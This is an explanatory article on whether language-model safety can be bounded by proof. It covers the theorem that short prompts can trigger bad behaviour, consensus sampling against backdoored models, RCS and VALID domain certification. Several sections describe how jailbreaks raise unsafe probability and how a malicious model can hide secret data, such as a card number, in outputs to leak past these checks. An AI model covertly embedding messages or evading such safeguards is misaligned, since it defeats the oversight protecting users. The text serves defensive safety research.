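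Neither set of conversations is large enough to detect very rare failures. With 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 responses. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once in that simulation would be 9.5%, yet a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures each day. They suggest including more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for this, as in importance sampling. That could reveal rare failures in familiar situations, but not those that arise only when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

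## Can a low unsafe probability be guaranteed by proof?

Sampling and simulation can't cover a jailbreak that nobody has written yet, but a proof could in principle. Proofs of this kind exist for systems that compare the probabilities several models give to the same output. For a single model, however, an early paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), proved that if the model meets certain conditions, some prompt will make it behave badly, however rarely it did so before.

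### A model as a mixture of good and bad

The Behavior Expectation Bounds framework scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a given behaviour, such as honesty. A model's expected behaviour score in a context is the average score of its possible next sentences, weighted by their probability.

They then write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

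P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊.

It is as if the model tossed a weighted coin before each text and then wrote all of it as either a bad author or a good one. Before any prompt, the bad author has probability α, which safety training can make very small. A prompt *s* changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

odds of the bad author after *s* = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

If the bad author is much more likely than the good author to write a prompt, that prompt is evidence for the bad author, so the model continues it as the bad author would.

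The theorem has three conditions:

1. α is greater than zero.
2. The two parts stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured by the log of the probability ratio, however long the text already is.
3. After every possible prompt, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ, which is a negative number.

For any small ε, there is then a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

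(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4), rounded up.

By condition 2, the log ratio for *n* sentences from P₋ averages more than βn, so at least one such text has a log ratio of at least βn. That text multiplies the odds of the bad author by at least e^(βn), which outweighs any fixed α once *n* is large enough.

The table shows how the bad author's probability grows if α is one in a million, β is 5, and each sentence contributes exactly β.

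| Sentences in the prompt | Probability of the bad author |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.00015 |
| 2 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.998 |

Lowering α by another factor of a million would add fewer than three sentences to the text an attacker needs. Drawing 1,000 responses and returning the best-behaved one adds ln(1000)/β, or about 1.4 sentences. A protective system prompt helps more, because the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as evidence for the good author.

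Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 models. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they approximated it with copies they had trained to behave badly. Their estimates put α between about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁸ and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives two to seven sentences. They estimated that the 13-billion-parameter chat model would become disagreeable after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. The default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

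They also found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger. For example, if training lowered α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² but raised β from 4 to 20, the prompt needed to trigger bad behaviour would shrink from three sentences to two.

### What the theorem doesn't show

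According to the abstract, prompts can trigger any behaviour that a model within the framework has a nonzero probability of showing. This does not hold for all models. Model A from the earlier comparison has an unsafe probability of 0.0001 in every context, so no prompt can raise it.

Model A fails the theorem's conditions because it can't contain a persistently bad author. It writes a thousand unsafe sentences in a row with probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. An author who was unsafe at least half the time after every prompt would do so with probability of at least about 10⁻³⁰¹. So α could be at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁹, and longer texts would push that limit towards zero. The theorem therefore depends heavily on condition 3, which requires part of the model to stay bad whatever the prompt. That is a much stronger assumption than a small chance of one bad sentence.

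Real models are probably more like the mixture than like Model A, since jailbreaks clearly work on them. But a successful jailbreak doesn't show that the mixture is the reason it worked. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how well such mixtures describe real models to future work. They also acknowledge that the theorem covers only the next sentence and assumes every sentence has a true score.

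They hope that limiting prompt length might protect a better-aligned model, because it takes a longer prompt to make such a model produce unsafe output. The theorem doesn't support this, because it gives only an upper bound on the length required. A shorter prompt may also work, as they note in their appendix.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) later proved, under its assumptions, that ways to jailbreak a language model still exist after training on human preferences. Both results concern what a model produces by itself. A system that rejects some of the model's outputs can have a different output distribution.

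### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues consider someone who has several models and believes that some are safe, but doesn't know which. If two models are about equally likely to write an answer, returning it adds little risk even if one of them is malicious, because the other would have written it about as often.

Consensus sampling turns this idea into an algorithm. It takes *k* models, the number *s* that the user assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds, *R*. Each round has three steps:

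1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that exact answer.
3. Return the answer with probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these values divided by the average of all *k*.

If no round returns an answer, the system abstains.

For example, a system might combine three models, two of which are assumed safe. If the models assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 to an answer, the system divides the mean of the two lowest by the mean of all three and accepts the answer with probability 0.025/0.03, or about 83%. If one model assigns an answer a probability of 0.3 and the other two assign it 10⁻⁹, the system accepts it with a probability of only about 10⁻⁸.

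The safety proof follows from step 3. In any one round, the chance of writing *y* is the average of all *k* probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the *s* lowest. This can't exceed the average that the *s* safest models give to *y*, since no group of *s* models can have a lower average than the *s* lowest values. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, the risk of one round is at most the mean risk of the *s* safest models. With up to *R* rounds,

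risk ≤ R × (mean unsafe probability of the *s* safest models).

The algorithm never uses the unsafe set U, so the bound holds for every possible U, including sets that contain security holes or secret messages no judge can detect.

The chance of abstaining depends on how much the models overlap. Let *Z* be the average of the *s* lowest probabilities, summed over all outputs. *Z* is 1 if the models are identical and falls to 0 if they agree on nothing. A round returns an answer with probability *Z*, so the system abstains with probability

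(1 − Z)^R.

For example, suppose the safe models each have a risk of 10⁻⁶, *R* is 10 and *Z* is 0.3. The system's risk is then at most 10⁻⁵, and it abstains about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A more exact calculation replaces the factor *R* with (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which lowers the bound to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. This factor never exceeds 1/*Z*, however many rounds the system runs. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no method that always gives an answer can guarantee a factor below 1/*Z*.

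### The problem of overlap

The safety bound holds even when the models disagree about everything, but then the system never answers. This is a serious problem for long texts. Suppose an answer has 100 places where two wordings are equally good, and two safe models differ only in how often they choose each one. One model picks the first wording 70% of the time, and the other picks it 30% of the time. Their overlap, which is the sum over all texts of the smaller of their two probabilities, is under 0.0002. If *Z* were 0.0001, the system would need about 7,000 rounds to answer half the time.

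Real models might do better than this, because a model that starts with one style of punctuation tends to keep to it. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which overlap was small even between models trained in the same way. They suggest using the method for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas, or having large models write short hints for one small, trusted model, which then writes the answer.

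Two small experiments tested consensus sampling. In the first, the outputs were random strings of 64 bits, and an unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in each string. Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more than short ones, as the theory predicts. A safe source matches a one-bit secret half the time by chance, so no method that relies on the safe sources could make such a match rare.

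The second experiment used images. Two sources were ordinary copies of Janus-Pro-7B, an open image generator, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in every image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images, although they looked normal. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such image for any of 30 prompts, whether it ran for one, two, three or four rounds. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

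This was an easy test. The two safe sources had identical distributions, which independently trained models never do, and the malicious source was very easy to detect because it gave its own image a probability of 1. *Z* was 0.5, so the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. With only 30 prompts, the results are compatible with these rates. The test confirms that the algorithm works as described, but provides little evidence about its use with real language models.

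A malicious model can still leak information by influencing which acceptable answer the system returns. It can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, or about 3.5 bits when *R* is 10. Over 20 responses, the limit is about 69 bits, which would allow the whole 67-bit card number to leak.

The guarantee also depends on *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe. If *s* is 2 but only one model is safe, the bound averages in an unsafe model's risk and becomes useless. Setting *s* to 1 is more cautious, but then a single malicious model can make the system abstain every time by giving the other models' answers a probability of zero. The proven limit on how often the system abstains requires most of the models to be safe.

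### Can the system always answer?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling (RCS), which never abstains. RCS runs the same *R* rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round ends in rejection, it takes up to *s* of the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these, it adds up the *k − s* highest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the answer with the largest total.

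The paper states that the risk is at most *k* times the mean risk of the safe models, plus a negligible amount. The derivation first arrives at

risk ≤ R × (mean risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the final step returns an unsafe answer. This formula is sound. The next step treats (1 − Z)^R as negligible because *R* can grow, but also requires *R* to be no larger than *k*, so that it can replace *R* with *k* in the first term. With a fixed group of models, *R* can't do both. If there are five models, *R* is 5 and *Z* is 0.1, then (1 − Z)^R is 0.59. The first term might be 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the second could be as high as 0.59. Getting (1 − Z)^R below 10⁻⁶ would take 132 rounds and therefore at least 132 models, even if *Z* didn't fall as the group grew.

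The claim fails when there is only one round (*R* = 1). RCS then returns the first answer whether or not it passes the test, so its risk is the average risk of all the models. With two safe models and one that is always unsafe, that average is at least one in three. The result of Kalai and colleagues on methods that always answer points to the same problem. When *Z* is 0.1, no such method can guarantee a factor below 10, so a factor of five would need a substantial extra term.

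A malicious model can also win the final step by giving its own answer a probability close to 1. In the image experiment, RCS with two rounds would return the image with the hidden number about 22% of the time, whereas consensus sampling would almost never return it.

RCS looks much better in the paper's experiments. These used probability distributions based on the outputs of three Qwen models on harmful requests, alongside simulated unsafe models. The "safe rate" is the share of runs that returned an answer from a safe model, so an abstention counts as a failure. The share of runs that returned an unsafe model's answer is 100% minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

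| Situation | Consensus sampling: safe author | Abstained | Unsafe author | RCS: safe author | Unsafe author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

RCS returned answers from unsafe models about twice as often as consensus sampling in the first and third situations. RCS looks better if we count only runs that produced an answer. In the first situation, 83% of these answers came from a safe model with RCS, compared with 72% with consensus sampling. With collusion, the figures were 68% and 9%. Which method is better therefore depends on whether refusing to answer is acceptable.

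However, which model wrote an answer is a poor measure of risk. Nobody judged the answers themselves, and consensus sampling is designed to accept an unsafe model's answer if safe models would be likely to give the same one. The abstention rates also show that (1 − Z)^R averaged more than 70% in these tests, so the term assumed to be negligible in the proof was very large.

The paper adds a feedback step that excludes models after someone finds their answers unsafe. This step identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. It could be useful, but it requires a way to recognise unsafe answers, and consensus sampling was designed to work without one. A compromise version abstains with probability 1/2 when every round fails, which would halve the second term of the bound.

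### Keeping a model on topic

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee for a narrower problem. A health service, for example, might want its chatbot to discuss only medicine, whatever users type. Their method, VALID, pairs a capable general model, *L*, with a small guide model, *G*, which they train only on text from the permitted domain and which never receives the user's prompt.

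The general model writes an answer *y* of *N* tokens in context *c*. The system returns it only if

L(y|c) ≤ 2^(bN) × G(y),

where *b* sets how far the two models may differ per token. Otherwise it tries again, up to *m* times in total, and then abstains. Each try can return *y* with probability of at most 2^(bN) × G(y), so for every context,

probability of returning *y* ≤ m × 2^(bN) × G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the context, so no jailbreak can raise the limit. An attacker can make the general model more likely to write an off-topic answer, but if that probability gets too high, the system rejects the answer.

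Suppose the general model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1, and *b* is 2. If the guide gives each token 0.05, as it might for a medical answer, the system accepts the answer, because the ratio of the general model's probability to the guide's is two per token, below the limit of four. If the guide gives each token 0.01, as it might for tax advice, the ratio is ten and the system rejects the answer. With one try, the system's probability of returning that exact tax advice is at most 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, in any context.

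This limits the probability of one exact text, whereas p(U|c) is the sum of the probabilities of all unsafe texts. If there are ten plausible off-topic choices for each token, there are 10¹⁰ such texts, and the limits add up to about 0.0001. With 30 choices per token, they add up to about 6, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable and instead use the highest limit for any single forbidden text as a "domain certificate", which they check on a finite set of off-topic examples.

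They suggest that a company with ten requests per second could aim for a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one off-topic response per year. This calculation treats the limit for each text as if it covered the whole off-topic set. If the set contained 1,000 texts and each had a probability of 10⁻⁹ per request, the company should expect about 300 off-topic responses per year.

VALID was tested on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. The medical test used Llama-3-8B as the general model and a guide with 184 million parameters. When the system was set to wrongly reject 10% of permitted answers, the upper limit on the probability of output was below 10⁻¹⁰ for at least 95% of the off-topic examples in every domain. In the medical test, the typical limit was about 24 orders of magnitude lower than the general model's probability of giving the same answer to an ordinary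 prompt.

Such numbers are less impressive than they sound, because any specific long text is improbable. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. VALID adds a limit that holds even when a user asks the model to repeat a given text, which could otherwise bring that text's probability close to 1.

Stricter certificates make the chatbot less useful. On a medical benchmark, the general model answered 73.4% of questions correctly. When Emde and colleagues counted a correct answer only if the system would also accept a correct written explanation, the score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. The guide is small, so it adds only modest computation, but someone has to train it, and each retry requires another answer from the general model. The guide couldn't replace the general model, since it performed much worse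 on its own.

An on-topic answer can still be unsafe, because the guide may not distinguish a correct dose from a fatal one if both sound medical. It can also accept an answer that is harmless only in another context. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a bad one to a question about how often to shower.

### Which contexts do the guarantees cover?

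The bounds of Nazeri and colleagues hold for one model in one context, so each new context needs a new computation. The results in this table apply more widely but have different requirements.

| Result | Requirement | Contexts | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior Expectation Bounds | The model contains a distinguishable part that stays bad after every prompt | At least one | A prompt that makes bad behaviour likely |
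| Consensus sampling | At least *s* of the models have low risk in the context | Every context where this is true | A limit on the total unsafe probability, for any unsafe set |
| RCS | The same, and (1 − Z)^R must be close to zero | Every context where both are true | A limit on the total unsafe probability |
| VALID | The guide gives forbidden texts very low probability | Every context | A limit on the probability of each exact text |

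Consensus sampling works best against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models to defeat it. It is much weaker against jailbreaks, because one prompt often works on many models. If a jailbreak raises every model's risk to 0.5, the bound is 1 or more for any *R* above 1, and the models' outputs may overlap enough for the system to return the unsafe answer.

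VALID's limit has no such gap and, unlike most cryptographic security, doesn't depend on how much computing power the attacker has. It also provides one way around the negative theorem of Wolf and colleagues. Their attack uses the prompt to change the model's output probabilities, but the guide's probabilities don't depend on the prompt. So far, the limit covers only individual texts, because nobody has shown that the limits for all forbidden texts add up to a small number.

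Consensus sampling limits the total risk, but the proof doesn't establish the safe models' own risk, which is 10⁻⁶ in the example. Establishing that figure separately by plain sampling would require about three million outputs from each safe model in every context of interest, all of them safe. Even that many samples wouldn't help if the harm is a hidden message that no judge can detect.
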